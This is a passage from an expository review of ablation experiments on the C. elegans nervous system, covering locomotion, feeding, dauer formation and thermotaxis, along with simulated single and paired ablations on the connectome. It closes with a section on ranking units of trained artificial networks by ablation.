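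Rakowski and colleagues emphasise that removing more neurons did not always do more damage. In their example, worms without AVB and PVC moved forward for 0.91 seconds at a time, while worms that had also lost AVD moved forward for 1.33 seconds. With five worms in each group, that difference is about as large as its standard error. Removing PVC from worms without AVA is better evidence, because it lengthened forward runs from 0.71 to 4.09 seconds.

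None of the operations stopped the worms from moving. Even worms that had lost AVA, AVB, AVE and PVC crawled forward for 0.6 seconds at a time and reversed almost nine times a minute. Rakowski and colleagues concluded that the direction of movement depends on the circuit's collective activity and that its neurons are partly redundant.

They also tried to infer from the ablations which neurons excite their targets and which inhibit them. They modeled the circuit's seven neuron classes and tried all 128 ways of making each class excitatory or inhibitory, each with 64 patterns of input from the rest of the nervous system. For each version, they simulated the 17 ablations and compared the results with the real worms. The best fit made all seven classes inhibitory, with an error of 0.3625. Making AVB excitatory instead raised the error only to 0.3651. Seventeen ablations were therefore too few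 to determine whether AVB excites or inhibits its targets, although most of the best-fitting versions made ASH and AVE inhibitory.

Seven neuron classes form 21 pairs and 127 combinations of any size. The table lists six pairs but not the classic example, the pair AVA and AVD, and the researchers removed AVE only as part of the quadruple operation. They tested all three pairs within only two of the four triples, so a three-way interaction can be calculated only for those two.

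### Feeding

The pharynx has its own nervous system of 20 neurons of 14 types, with only one known connection to the rest of the nervous system. Avery and Horvitz (1989), in *Pharyngeal pumping continues after laser killing of the pharyngeal nervous system*, killed many subsets of these neurons. They found that worms feed with two separately controlled muscle movements. Pumping draws in bacteria, and a wave of contraction called isthmus peristalsis carries the food through the narrow middle of the pharynx.

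Avery and Horvitz found that one neuron, M4, was both necessary and sufficient for isthmus peristalsis. No operation stopped pumping completely, even when they killed all 20 pharyngeal neurons. When they killed every pharyngeal neuron except M4, the worms survived and could reproduce, though they grew slowly and were starved. Avery and Horvitz suggested from this result that hermaphrodites in the laboratory can do without most of their nervous system.

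Removing 13 types of neuron together is much stronger evidence than 13 single ablations would have been, because it shows that survival doesn't depend on having at least one of them. But neurons outside the pharynx could still have helped.

The worms probably did receive such help. In a later experiment, researchers put the histamine-gated channel into every neuron. After 15 minutes on histamine, more than 80 worms had stopped pumping completely. The pharynx therefore needs some signal from the nervous system. When its own neurons are dead, that signal probably comes from the other 282 neurons. They have no synapses on the pharyngeal muscle, but acetylcholine they release elsewhere may reach it.

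Whether a neuron is dispensable also depends on whether the worm has to feed well or only survive. Pharyngeal neurons called MC are the main drivers of fast pumping. *Optical silencing of body wall muscles induces pumping inhibition in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Takahashi and Takagi, 2017) reports that ablating the other pharyngeal neurons has no significant effect on the pumping rate. Worms without MC survive, but they pump and grow slowly and are small and pale.

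Other neurons can also excite the pharynx. In *Neural and genetic degeneracy underlies Caenorhabditis elegans feeding behavior*, Trojanowski, Padovan-Merhar and colleagues call this degeneracy because structurally different parts can produce the same excitation. The neuron I1 acts through both MC and another neuron type, M2, and its route depends on the worm's state.

In *An opioid-like system regulating feeding behavior in C. elegans*, Cheong, Artyukhin and colleagues (2015) asked what keeps a worm pumping without MC. They suspected neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act far from the neurons that release them. Mutants that lacked most neuropeptides pumped at the normal rate, so testing this loss alone would have missed the neuropeptides' role. The researchers then gave these mutants a second mutation, in *eat-2*, that blocks MC's signal to the muscle. The double mutants pumped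 only a third as fast as worms with the *eat-2* mutation alone.

To find which neuropeptides were involved, they started from worms without the MC signal and reduced the activity of 115 neuropeptide genes one at a time. Reducing seven of them slowed growth, and *nlp-24* had the largest effect. Reducing two others improved growth, so some neuropeptides seem to hold back the pumping that remains without MC. Gong and colleagues used the same strategy to find backup heads in GPT-2 small.

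The backup also has a role in intact worms. Well-fed *nlp-24* mutants pumped normally, but after an hour without food they pumped more slowly than ordinary worms. Starved worms pump at a low rate that doesn't depend on MC, and *nlp-24* helps sustain it. The gene is easy to overlook because experimenters usually keep worms on plentiful food.

### Four classes and the dauer larva

A young *C. elegans* larva can develop normally or become a dauer, a larval form specialised for harsh conditions. Food favours normal development, and a pheromone that signals crowding favours the dauer. In *Control of larval development by chemosensory neurons in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bargmann and Horvitz (1991) killed four classes of sensory neuron (ADF, ASG, ASI and ASJ), and the worms became dauers whatever the conditions.

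A survey that removed at most two classes at a time would not include this operation. The worm's 118 classes form about 7.7 million groups of four, far too many to test blindly. Bargmann and Horvitz could find the combination because they were studying a response to chemicals, so they could concentrate on the neurons that sense chemicals.

ASJ differs from the other three classes, however. Schackwitz, Inoue and Thomas found in *Chemosensory neurons function in parallel to mediate a pheromone response* that ADF, ASI and ASG prevent dauer formation, while ASJ promotes it. Killing ASJ should therefore make dauers less likely to form. But ASJ also helps worms leave the dauer stage, so killing it may keep them there once the other three are gone. If so, the result of killing all four classes reflects both the loss of three that can substitute for one another and the loss of ASJ's help in leaving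 the dauer stage.

The three neuron types that prevent dauer formation probably do not contribute equally. ASI produces a signalling protein, DAF-7, that promotes normal development. When researchers later used caspases to kill ASI alone, the worms tended to become dauers, and only a fraction grew directly into adults. Caspases may kill the cells earlier or more completely than a laser does. Removing one part of a group may therefore have a strong effect with one method, even if another method seems to require removing four.

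### Finding cooler ground

*C. elegans* remembers the temperature at which it grew up with food. When it is somewhere warmer, it moves towards the cold by making longer runs in that direction and shorter runs towards the warmth. Three classes of sensory neuron, AFD, AWC and ASI, contribute to this behaviour. Researchers have used caspases to kill them separately and in pairs.

The effect of killing AFD depended on the temperatures used. Among worms raised at 15°C and placed at 21°C, killing AFD alone abolished the preference for colder runs. Among worms raised at 20°C and placed at 26°C, killing AFD had little effect, either alone or together with AWC, but killing AFD and ASI together abolished the preference. AFD is therefore essential at the lower temperatures, but forms a synthetic essential pair with ASI at the higher ones, even though both groups started six degrees above the temperature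 at which they were raised.

Killing ASI alone would not have revealed its importance. In some tests, worms without ASI preferred the cold more strongly than intact worms did. At the lower temperatures, killing AWC alone weakened the preference, but killing ASI as well restored it, a suppressive interaction in which ASI seems to weaken the preference once AWC is gone. At the higher temperatures, however, ASI could sustain the behaviour when AFD was missing. The ASI results also come from an unusual sample, since only worms that had escaped the dauer stage could be tested.

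These neurons are degenerate, since each has other functions. For example, AWC detects odours, while ASI affects dauer formation and feeding. Cheong and colleagues found that naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, slows pumping in starved worms only if ASI is present. Worms can also reach the same overall preference for the cold in different ways. When researchers restored the temperature response to only some of the sensory neurons in mutant worms, the preference returned, but the lengths of the worms' runs still differed from normal.

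### Silencing AWC briefly or throughout development

After two or three hours without food, worms no longer favour runs toward colder temperatures and wander without a preferred direction. *Feeding state functionally reconfigures a sensory circuit to drive thermosensory behavioral plasticity* traces this change to AWC. Hunger strengthens AWC's responses to temperature, and AWC then inhibits the interneuron class AIA, which disrupts the cold-seeking that AFD normally drives.

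The evidence for this account came from acute silencing, in which researchers shut down a neuron only during the test. Yeon, Takeishi and Sengupta (2021), in *Chronic vs acute manipulations reveal degeneracy in a thermosensory neuron network*, repeated the experiments with chronic silencing, which lasted throughout development after hatching. They gave the chosen neurons an overactive potassium channel that keeps them quiet. They then put groups of 15 worms, raised at 20°C, on a surface that ranged from 23 to 28°C, and calculated

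$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{time in colder runs} - \text{time in warmer runs}}{\text{total time in runs}}$$

A positive value means that the worms favour the cold. Ordinary worms have a positive bias when fed and lose it after three hours of starvation. The experiment tested whether starvation would still remove the bias after each kind of silencing.

| Neurons silenced | When | Does starvation still remove the bias? |
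|---|---|---|
| None | – | Yes |
| AWC | During the test | No |
| AWC | Throughout development | Yes |
| ASI | During the test | Yes |
| ASI | Throughout development | Yes |
| AWC and ASI | Throughout development | No |

Silencing AWC only during the test made starved worms move toward the cold as if they had been fed, so by this method AWC is essential for the effect of starvation. When AWC was silenced throughout development, starvation disrupted the behaviour as usual, and AWC appeared dispensable. Killing AWC with caspases gave the same result as chronic silencing.

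The two methods used different promoters, so the chronic silencing might have affected AWC less reliably. Yeon and colleagues therefore repeated the chronic silencing with a promoter from the acute experiments. Starvation still removed the bias, so the duration or timing of the silencing more likely explains the difference.

Silencing AWC and ASI together throughout development abolished the effect of starvation. In the chronic experiments, the two classes therefore form a synthetic essential pair. However, ASI does not take over when AWC is suddenly silenced in a worm that developed with a working AWC. The redundancy seems to arise because AWC has been missing for a long time, so the chronic results alone could wrongly suggest that either class is normally sufficient.

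Chronic silencing can also make a neuron look more important, so researchers can't correct for it by assuming that it always hides a neuron's role. AIZ, another interneuron class in the circuit, had no detectable role when researchers silenced it during the test, but silencing it throughout development weakened the preference for the cold in both fed and starved worms. Yeon and colleagues suggest that long-term silencing of AIZ may disrupt the control of reversals and turns. AIA was necessary for cold-seeking under both methods.

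### How ASI might take over

In an earlier experiment, researchers permanently blocked AWC from releasing glutamate, its main transmitter. Starvation no longer affected the behaviour, so ASI had not compensated, even though the block lasted as long as the silencing in the chronic experiments. To explain this, Yeon and colleagues proposed that AWC also releases a peptide, and that ASI takes over only if the peptide is absent for a long time. Blocking glutamate would leave the peptide in place, while silencing or killing AWC would remove both.

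If this proposal is right, losing the peptide alone should have no visible effect, because ASI would take over, but losing both the peptide and ASI should abolish the effect of starvation. The researchers tested three genes for insulin-like peptides that AWC produces. Starvation affected *ins-32* mutants normally, but not those in which ASI had also been silent throughout development. Mutants lacking both *ins-26* and *ins-35* still responded to starvation when ASI was silent, so the result depended on which insulin-like peptides were missing.

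The experiment supports a role for *ins-32* but leaves part of the model unresolved. The mutants lacked the gene throughout the body, so the critical peptide may not come from AWC. They also still had AWC neurons that could release glutamate, so if losing the peptide only recruited ASI as a backup, AWC should have been enough when ASI was silent. So the loss of *ins-32* must also make AWC less effective, or change the circuit so that AWC's signal is no longer enough.

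Yeon and colleagues consider rewiring as an alternative explanation. During development, the remaining neurons might form different synapses or take on new functions, which could explain why AIZ matters only after chronic silencing. The researchers favour changes in peptide signalling because the worm has an extensive network of signals that travel outside synapses. Neither explanation has direct support, because their experiments measured behaviour and did not examine synapses or what ASI released. A third possibility is that adult worms can no longer compensate, in which case even prolonged silencing would have to begin early to trigger compensation. Silencing AWC for several days, starting in adulthood, would help separate the effect of duration from that of age.

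The distinction applies to most of the experiments described above. Rakowski and colleagues killed neurons in the first larval stage and tested the worms as young adults, so the remaining neurons had days to adjust. The interactions in their table may therefore describe a circuit that developed without the killed neurons, and acutely silencing the same pairs could give different values.

### How many pairs researchers have tested

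The 118 neuron classes in *Molecular topography of an entire nervous system* form 6,903 pairs. The experiments above cover ten of them, or about 0.14%: the six in the locomotion table, AVA with AVD, and the three possible pairs of AFD, AWC and ASI. Other laboratories have tested more pairs, but nobody seems to have published a full count. Even 300 would be only about 4%, and most would have been tested on one or two behaviours with a single method.

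Testing classes instead of individual neurons makes a full survey smaller, but filming all 6,903 pairs of classes at the rate Chew and colleagues filmed their worms would still take nearly four years of continuous recording. Genetic methods could at least avoid the surgery. Researchers produced worms without two of the temperature-sensing classes by crossing strains that each lacked one. If there were a strain for every class, researchers could breed worms lacking any pair, but many classes still lack a promoter specific enough to make such a strain.

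Recent large projects have not isolated the interaction of each pair of neurons. *Atlas of Neuron Perturbations Affecting Behavioral Timing in C. elegans* used chemical silencing that can be switched quickly, which suits the study of acute effects. Reducing activity in AIB and RIB suppressed forward movement for a long time, while reducing it in most of the other chemotaxis interneurons tested had only a brief effect. The collection of light-silenced strains covers far more neuron classes, but it silences them only in fixed groups, which don't separate out individual pairs.

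The largest survey of neuron pairs in living worms used stimulation instead of ablation. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* reports measurements on 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head, in which researchers activated one neuron with light and recorded the response of the other. These measurements show which neurons can influence each other, including through signals that travel outside synapses, but not whether a behaviour would survive the loss of both neurons. The only exhaustive results on the loss of pairs come from simulations, and researchers have checked only a few of the simulations' predictions in living worms, including predictions about PDB and the DD neurons.

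## Simulating every single and double ablation on the worm's wiring diagram

A computer can remove every pair of neurons from the connectome in turn, but the connectome does not record behaviour, so the researcher has to choose what counts as damage. Yan and colleagues found that the adult worm's wiring is so dense that signals from the touch neurons can still reach every muscle after any one class of neurons is removed. Testing only whether signals reach the muscles would therefore detect no damage from removing single classes, so they measured how many muscles the touch neurons could control independently of one another.

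### Counting controllable muscles

Yan and colleagues gave each of the 279 neurons and 95 body-wall muscles a single number for its activity. They assumed that activity stays close to a resting state, where the equations for how it changes are approximately linear:

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx$$

Here $x$ lists the activities of all 374 cells, and $\dot{x}$ lists their rates of change. The matrix $A$ has a non-zero entry wherever one cell connects to another. The matrix $B$ feeds the input signals $u$ into the touch neurons (ALML, ALMR and AVM for the head, PLML and PLMR for the tail). The matrix $C$ selects the muscles, so $y$ lists muscle activities.

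The number of muscles that the input can control independently is the rank of the controllability matrix:

$$K = [\,CB,\; CAB,\; CA^2B,\; \ldots,\; CA^{373}B\,]$$

Each block covers routes one connection longer than the block before it. The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column is a combination of the others.

Two networks of three cells show what the rank measures. Suppose cell 1 receives the input and connects to cells 2 and 3 with strengths $a$ and $b$. The signal reaches both in one step, so the only non-zero column for these two cells is $(a, b)$ and the rank is 1. Both cells respond, but always in the ratio $a$ to $b$, so the input can't set them separately. Now suppose cell 1 connects only to cell 2, and cell 2 to cell 3, each with strength 1. The columns are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the rank is 2. The signal reaches the two cells at different times, so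 an input that varies over time can set them separately. In the model, two or three touch neurons can control dozens of muscles because routes of different lengths can carry independent signals.

Yan and colleagues used structural controllability, a version of the theory that requires knowing which connections exist, but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit.

In the intact network, 89 of the 95 muscles are independently controllable. A neuron is essential by this measure if removing it lowers that number. The affected muscle can still contract, but no longer independently of some others, so the change in the worm's movement may be slight. Towlson, Vértes and colleagues (2018) stress in *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework* that this loss of control is not paralysis.

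Yan and colleagues removed each of the 103 neuron classes in turn. Removing any of nine classes lowered the number of controllable muscles: the seven main classes of motor neuron in the body, the interneuron class AVA, and PDB. When they analyzed control of the motor neurons instead of the muscles, removing AVB, AVD or PVC also reduced control. Earlier experiments had already linked all of these classes except PDB to movement. This agreement only weakly supports the method, since anyone would expect the main motor neurons to matter. The method also missed SMB and RIV, two classes whose removal clearly affects movement in living worms.

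PDB was a better test because it has few synapses and nobody had connected it with locomotion. It is one of five motor neurons that supply a group of seven muscles near the tail. The five carry independent signals, so the touch neurons can control five of the seven muscles. Without PDB, they can control only four.

The model also predicted different effects for neurons within the DD class, whose six members have similar patterns of connections. DD04, DD05 and DD06 belong to a group of 13 motor neurons supplying 15 muscles, so losing any one of them reduces the number of controllable muscles from 13 to 12. DD01, DD02 and DD03 pass signals to a different group of 16 muscles, supplied by 27 neurons. Removing any one of these three leaves 26 neurons, and all 16 muscles remain controllable.

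### Laser tests of PDB and the DD neurons

Yan and colleagues tested PDB and four of the DD neurons by killing each one separately in living worms. They filmed the worms crawling freely on food, although the model's inputs represent touch. They compared postures using four "eigenworms", basic shapes that combine in different proportions to reproduce most of the worm's postures. The first captures large bends of the body, and the fourth captures small movements of the head and tail.

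| Neuron killed | Worms | Mock-ablated worms | Predicted effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 43 | 35 | Yes | Fewer sharp turns towards the belly |
| DD05 | 48 | 58 | Yes | Less tail movement |
| DD04 | 18 | 23 | Yes | Similar to DD05 |
| DD02 | 52 | 58 | No | No significant difference |
| DD03 | 21 | 23 | No | No significant difference |

Worms usually make their sharpest turns towards the belly side. Mock-ablated worms did so in 81.9% of these turns, compared with 63.8% for worms without PDB. (Towlson and colleagues later gave the figures as 86% and 66%.)

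All five results match the predictions, but the statistical support is weaker than that agreement suggests. Yan and colleagues ran many t-tests with a threshold of 0.05 and did not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. According to Chew and colleagues, the software calculates 702 features for each video. Even if killing a neuron had no effect, testing every feature would produce about 35 results below 0.05. Yan and colleagues focused on the eigenworm features, which reduces the number of comparisons, but readers can't tell how many they made besides the ones they highlighted.

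For PDB, the four highlighted eigenworm results have P values between 0.015 and 0.043. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would lower it to 0.0125, and none of the four would pass. That correction is too strict here because the four features overlap, but it shows how close the results are to the threshold. The result for turns is much stronger, with a P value below 0.0005, but the sample of more than 125 seems to count turns, not worms. Several turns by one worm are not independent evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The researchers also chose to examine turns because of the eigenworm results, so the two findings are not independent confirmation of each other.

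The DD results are more convincing. The four P values for DD04 and DD05 are 0.0008, 0.002, 0.029 and 0.03, and two of them would remain significant after correction for all eight comparisons (four neurons and two features). The same feature changed in two separate experiments, and it reflects movement near the muscles where the model predicted a loss of control. The lack of an effect is less certain for DD03 than for DD02 because, according to Chew and colleagues' records, the experiment with DD03 and DD04 was a single run with about 20 worms per group, while the other had two runs and about 50 per group.

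### All 38,781 pairs

In *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, Emma Towlson and Albert-László Barabási used the same model to remove individual neurons instead of classes. They found that 20 of the 279 neurons were essential on their own. They then removed every pair, and 5,428 of the 38,781 removals lowered the number of controllable muscles.

| Members of the pair | Pairs | Pairs that lose control |
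|---|---|---|
| Two essential neurons | 190 | 190 |
| One essential neuron | 5,180 | 5,180 |
| No essential neuron | 33,411 | 58 |

The last row includes one trivial pair, PLML and PLMR, which are the only inputs for a touch near the tail. The other 57 are synthetic essential pairs and make up 0.17% of the pairs without an essential neuron. About 99% of the pairs whose ablation causes a loss of control therefore contain a neuron that single ablations would already have found.

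For almost all pairs, the loss from removing both neurons equals the sum of the single losses. Apart from the trivial pair, the only 62 exceptions are the 57 synthetic essential pairs and five others. In one of these five, removing AS11 alone loses one muscle and removing RID alone loses none, but removing both loses two, an interaction of +1. The other four pairs combine AVAL or AVAR with AS08 or DA07. Removing either neuron in these pairs loses one muscle, and removing both loses only that same muscle, so the interaction is −1.

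### Why VA09 and VA10 matter together

The motor neurons VA09 and VA10 are an example of a synthetic essential pair. They help supply two muscles, MVL18 and MVR18, whose only other inputs come from VB08 and VD09. The four neurons probably receive only three independent signals between them, so the activity of some must be correlated. Controlling the two muscles separately takes two independent signals. Removing either VA09 or VA10 alone leaves at least two. If both are removed, VB08 and VD09 probably carry only one, and the worm loses separate control of the muscles.

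The shortage probably extends beyond these two muscles. In the supplement to *Synthetic ablations*, VB08 and VD09 also form a synthetic essential pair. So do any two of nine motor neurons in this part of the body, which accounts for 36 of the 57 pairs. Another 17 consist of the interneurons AVBL and DVB paired with each other, or either one paired with one of eight of those nine motor neurons. These interneurons are one step further from the muscles, and losing one reduces the number of independent signals that reach the motor neurons. The last four pairs are PDA with RID and the three possible pairs among AS07, DA06 and DB04.

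Nearly all of the 57 pairs describe the same region near the tail, which has one independent signal to spare, so they are not 57 separate discoveries. To reduce control of a region, an experimenter has to remove one more neuron than the region has spare signals. That means removing one neuron if there are no spares, two if there is one, and three if there are two.

The triple ablations follow this pattern. Towlson and Barabási tested all 3,580,779 triplets and found 46 that were essential but contained neither an essential neuron nor a synthetic essential pair. Twenty of these come from a group of six neurons that are the only ones supplying four muscles. Removing any three of the six leaves three signals for four muscles. Four more triplets come from a group of four neurons that supply two muscles, and one consists of the three neurons that provide the only connections to a single muscle.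 The other 21 have more complicated connections, and 20 of those contain AVBR.

DD02 belongs to the group of six. Removing it alone made no difference in either the model or the laser test, and it is not in any of the 57 pairs, so a survey limited to pairs would have classed it as dispensable. But it is in half of the group's 20 triplets.

### Why single ablations find so much

In the model, single ablations identify nearly every pair of neurons that matters, partly because of how the model measures damage. It treats each muscle as either controllable or not, so removing a neuron doesn't change the count of controllable muscles if it only weakens control. No single ablation lowered the count by more than one, so the ranking has only two levels, with 20 neurons tied at the top and 259 at the bottom. AVAL, AVAR and PDB rank equally, although removing AVA impairs living worms far more than removing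 PDB does. DVA is among the 259 at the bottom, despite its large effect on forward runs in living worms.

The model also omits much of what makes ablations in living worms hard to interpret. Its remaining neurons do not change to compensate for a removal. Removing a second neuron can never restore control in the model, whereas removing PVC partly restored forward runs in living worms without AVA. The model also leaves out peptides and other signals that travel outside synapses.

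The survey was also limited to removing at most three neurons at a time, so it did not include removing AVA and AVD together, which requires killing four. The model does predict damage in this case, but only because AVAL and AVAR are already essential alone, so it does not capture the redundancy found in the experiment on living worms.

### How the wiring diagram affects the result

The synthetic essential pairs depend heavily on the version of the connectome. Towlson and Barabási repeated part of their analysis on a revised wiring diagram from 2019. To match their earlier results most closely, they dropped connections made up of only one or two synapses. On this version, 53 of the 57 pairs still reduced control when removed, which they took as a sign of robustness.

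The supplement's lists of neurons support a different reading. The original 20 neurons remained individually essential on the new diagram, and 12 more became so, including PDA and all nine motor neurons from the region near the tail. Of the original 57 pairs, the 53 that still reduce control each contain at least one of these 12, and the other four contain none. None of the 57 is therefore a synthetic essential pair on the new diagram. The region near the tail still looks vulnerable, but it no longer has a spare signal. The researchers did not search all pairs again, so the new diagram may contain synthetic essential pairs that the original lacked.

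The number of neurons that are essential on their own also depends on the cut-off for weak connections. With every connection included, there were 15. Dropping connections of one or two synapses raised the number to 32, while the strictest cut-off gave 24, and PDB was no longer among them. In contrast, Towlson and colleagues found that the original predictions about classes survived the random deletion of 420 weak connections, about 14% of the network. Systematic revisions of the map evidently matter more than random errors, at least for pairs.

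Towlson and colleagues later suspected that treating gap junctions as two-way connections overestimates how much control the real worm has. When they left gap junctions out, the neuron classes AVB, PVC and RID also became essential for controlling muscles. AVB and RID belong to some of the synthetic essential pairs, so part of the apparent redundancy may come from signals that real gap junctions can't carry.

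Connectome data are also incomplete for many of the pairs. Of the 57, 19 include a neuron with missing connections and 11 include one that anatomists have only partly mapped. Towlson and Barabási considered the other 27 the best candidates for experiments, but did not test any pairs in living worms. Testing them would require strains in which each target class has its own fluorescent marker, and mock-ablated controls for every combination of markers.

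### Linear equations and a nonlinear worm

The model is linear, but real neurons do not respond linearly. A theorem shows that if the linear version of a system is controllable along a particular course of activity, the nonlinear system is too. Towlson and colleagues acknowledge that the nonlinear system may or may not be controllable when the linear version is not. The theorem therefore can't confirm that a neuron is essential, since a neuron counts as essential when the linear model loses control without it.

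Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, challenged Yan and colleagues' claim. They ranked the nodes in 43 plant-pollinator networks and a yeast gene network by how well keeping a single species or gene at a high level helped the nonlinear network recover from collapse. A second, linear ranking used how often each node appeared in the smallest sets of nodes that could control a linear version of the network. The two rankings usually ran in opposite directions, with well-connected nodes helping recovery most but appearing less often in the controlling sets. For the worm, the linear ranking was nearly uniform across neurons, and it made the average muscle almost twice as important as the average motor neuron, which makes no biological sense.

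This is good evidence against using that linear ranking to decide where to intervene in a nonlinear network, but weaker evidence against the worm predictions, which come from a different calculation. Jiang and Lai asked where an outside controller should apply signals. Yan and colleagues fixed the inputs at the touch neurons and asked what is lost with each removal. Jiang and Lai also based their objection partly on action potentials, the all-or-nothing pulses of many animals' neurons. *C. elegans* neurons rely mainly on graded changes in voltage, as *The Controllability of Caenorhabditis elegans Neural Network from Larva to Adult* (2025) explains, though the paper's equations for those changes are still nonlinear.

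Gates and Rocha (2016), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, tested methods that use only a network's wiring to identify the parts needed to control it. They used small networks of on-off switches and three models of biochemical regulation. Once they specified how each part responded to its inputs, they found that the methods sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated how many parts were needed, and could pick the wrong ones. A list of essential neurons based on wiring alone may therefore include neurons that aren't essential and miss some that are. This makes the laser tests important, but they cover only five neurons and no pairs.

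### Disrupting the flow of signals

In *Flow-Based Network Analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome*, Bacik, Schaub and colleagues (2016) also simulated every single and double ablation, but they measured damage differently. They simulated a signal spreading through the same 279 neurons, where each neuron divided the signal among its outgoing connections in proportion to the number of synapses in each. They scattered a small share of the signal evenly across the network to represent random outside influences.

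The signal tends to linger among densely connected neurons before it spreads further. The researchers divided the neurons into communities that hold the signal for longer than chance would predict. These communities are small over short times and merge as the time gets longer. A medium-scale division has six communities, arranged roughly along the worm's body, and a coarser one has three.

Bacik and colleagues scored each ablation by deleting the neuron, recalculating the communities over all time scales, and finding the division most similar to the original. The score, called community variation, is the remaining difference between the two divisions and ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1. Unlike the number of controllable muscles, it can take many values and does not depend on any particular input or behaviour.

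Ablating the motor neuron DD03 or the head neuron SMDDR had the most severe effects at the medium scale. After either ablation, nothing resembling the original six communities appeared at any time scale. Ablating DD02, VD01 or VD02 also caused severe disruption. At coarser scales, interneuron ablations had larger effects on average than motor neuron ablations.

The researchers searched the 38,781 pairs for combinations that did more damage than the single ablations would suggest. Nine pairs ranked in the top 1% at both the medium scale and the three-community scale. Eight of the nine contain AIAR, the right-hand member of the interneuron class AIA. Its partners are the sensory neuron AQR, the interneurons AVEL and PVCR, and five motor neurons. In all nine pairs, the two neurons are not directly connected, so testing only connected pairs would have missed them all.

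Bacik and colleagues call these pairs "supra-additive", but they compared each joint score with the average of the two single scores, not with their sum. Suppose two neurons each score 0.2 alone and 0.4 together. The joint score equals the sum, so the interaction is zero, but it is twice the average. The same happens if one neuron scores 0.4 alone, the other scores 0, and the pair scores 0.4, even though the second neuron adds nothing. The researchers used quantile regression to find pairs whose joint scores were unusually high compared with other pairs that had similar averages. These pairs are good candidates for a positive interaction, but being selected this way does not establish one.

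The 1% cut-off also fixes the number of selected pairs at about 388 for each scale, whether strong combined effects are common or absent. That number therefore can't be compared with the 57 synthetic essential pairs to estimate how often neurons back each other up. Two unrelated lists of 388 would share about four pairs by chance, so an overlap of nine is higher than expected, but not by a wide margin. The repeated appearance of AIAR is harder to attribute to chance, although the eight pairs that include it are not independent findings.

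AIAL, the left-hand partner of AIAR, is much less prominent in the double ablations. Experiments that remove the whole AIA class can't test this asymmetry. An experimenter would have to kill AIAR and AIAL separately, each along with the same second neuron.

### Rankings that disagree

The results of the two simulations differ most clearly for DD02 and DD03. Bacik and colleagues rated both among the most disruptive neurons to remove, but in Yan and colleagues' model removing either changed nothing, and the laser tests showed no significant effect on movement.

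The disagreement arises partly because the network of Bacik and colleagues has no muscles, which are the main targets of the DD neurons. DD06 therefore has no outgoing connections in that network, although it is essential in the control model. A DD neuron's score in the flow analysis depends on its links with other neurons, which may have little to do with how well the worm can bend.

The laser tests don't show that the flow analysis was wrong about DD02 and DD03. Yan and colleagues' model predicts where on the body a loss of control should appear, so an experiment can contradict it. The flow analysis predicts a change in the communities, which does not imply any particular change in behaviour. Killing DD03 might affect how the worm coordinates several responses, or it might affect nothing that matters to the worm. Until someone derives a specific behavioural prediction from the flow analysis,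 a normal crawl on food can't refute it, and this is a weakness of the analysis.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2016) produced a third ranking in *Vulnerability-Based Critical Neurons, Synapses, and Pathways in the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome*. They removed each of the 279 neurons in turn and measured the change in three properties of the network: clustering (how often a neuron's neighbours also connect to each other), efficiency (which is high when the routes between neurons are short) and betweenness (the average number of shortest routes that run through a neuron). They called a neuron critical if removing it changed any of these properties by more than three standard deviations above the average change.

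Twelve neurons met this standard for at least one property, but only AVAL and AVAR met it for more than one, so whether each of the other ten made the list depended on which properties the researchers measured. AVAL and AVAR are also the only two of the 12 that are among the 20 essential neurons in the control model. Random lists of those lengths would share about one neuron. Removing either AVAL or AVAR also strongly disrupts one of the divisions in the flow analysis, so the AVA class stands out in all three approaches. AVA has more connections than any other class, and living worms move very differently without it. PDB is essential in the control model but not critical by any of Kim and colleagues' measures.

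The results of behavioural tests also depend on the measure used. Eigenworms describe the shape of the whole body and can miss serious defects. Worms with a mutation in *unc-2*, a gene for a calcium channel, have impaired signalling from all their neurons and move very abnormally. Towlson and colleagues point out that these worms' eigenworm statistics still usually overlap with those of normal worms. An experiment that relied only on those statistics could miss a defect much larger than the loss of one motor neuron would probably cause.

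Despite the normal results for DD02 and DD03, killing them may therefore still affect the response to touch, the movement of particular muscles, or crawling without food. A search for the 57 synthetic essential pairs would have the same problem, since killing any one pair should remove the worm's independent control of only one muscle. Towlson and colleagues suggest measuring changes in shape at specific points along the body, which would relate more closely to the muscles that the model predicts the worm can no longer control independently.

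## Ranking the units of trained networks by single ablation

Researchers can ablate every unit of a trained network itself, whereas a simulation can rank all of the worm's neurons only within a model of the worm. They choose a task and a score, such as accuracy or the logit margin, replace each unit's output in turn, and sort the units by how much the score changes. Ranking $n$ units takes $n + 1$ evaluations, including one of the intact network for comparison.

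### How the replacement value changes the order

The value that replaces a unit's output can determine which unit ranks first. Suppose a network's output is the sum of three units' outputs, and the intact network always produces the correct number. The score is the average squared error over four prompts, two about the Colosseum and two about the Louvre, with one of each pair in English and the other in Italian. Unit A always outputs 6. Unit B outputs 2 for the Colosseum and −2 for the Louvre. Unit C outputs 3 for English and −3 for Italian. For resample ablation, the researcher replaces a unit's output with its output on the prompt about the other landmark in the same language.

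| Unit | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Each method ranks a different unit first. Zero ablation ranks A first because it removes the constant 6 that the network depends on. Mean ablation preserves that constant, so A ranks last and C, whose output varies most, ranks first. Swapping only the landmark changes B but not A or C, so B ranks first. Swapping the language instead would give C a score of 36 and the other two a score of 0.

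Mean ablation, which sets a unit to its average output, can do more damage than setting the unit to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The units they ablated were feature maps, each of which applies one filter at every position in the image. Mean ablation may have done more damage because a unit's average can be a value it rarely or never outputs. If a unit outputs 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 5, which it never produces. But zero is a common output in these networks, because their nonlinear function turns every negative sum into 0.

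### Selective units in image classifiers

Neuroscientists have long paid special attention to neurons that respond to one kind of stimulus. Morcos and colleagues used single ablation to find out whether such units matter more in trained networks. They measured how selective each unit was for one class of image:

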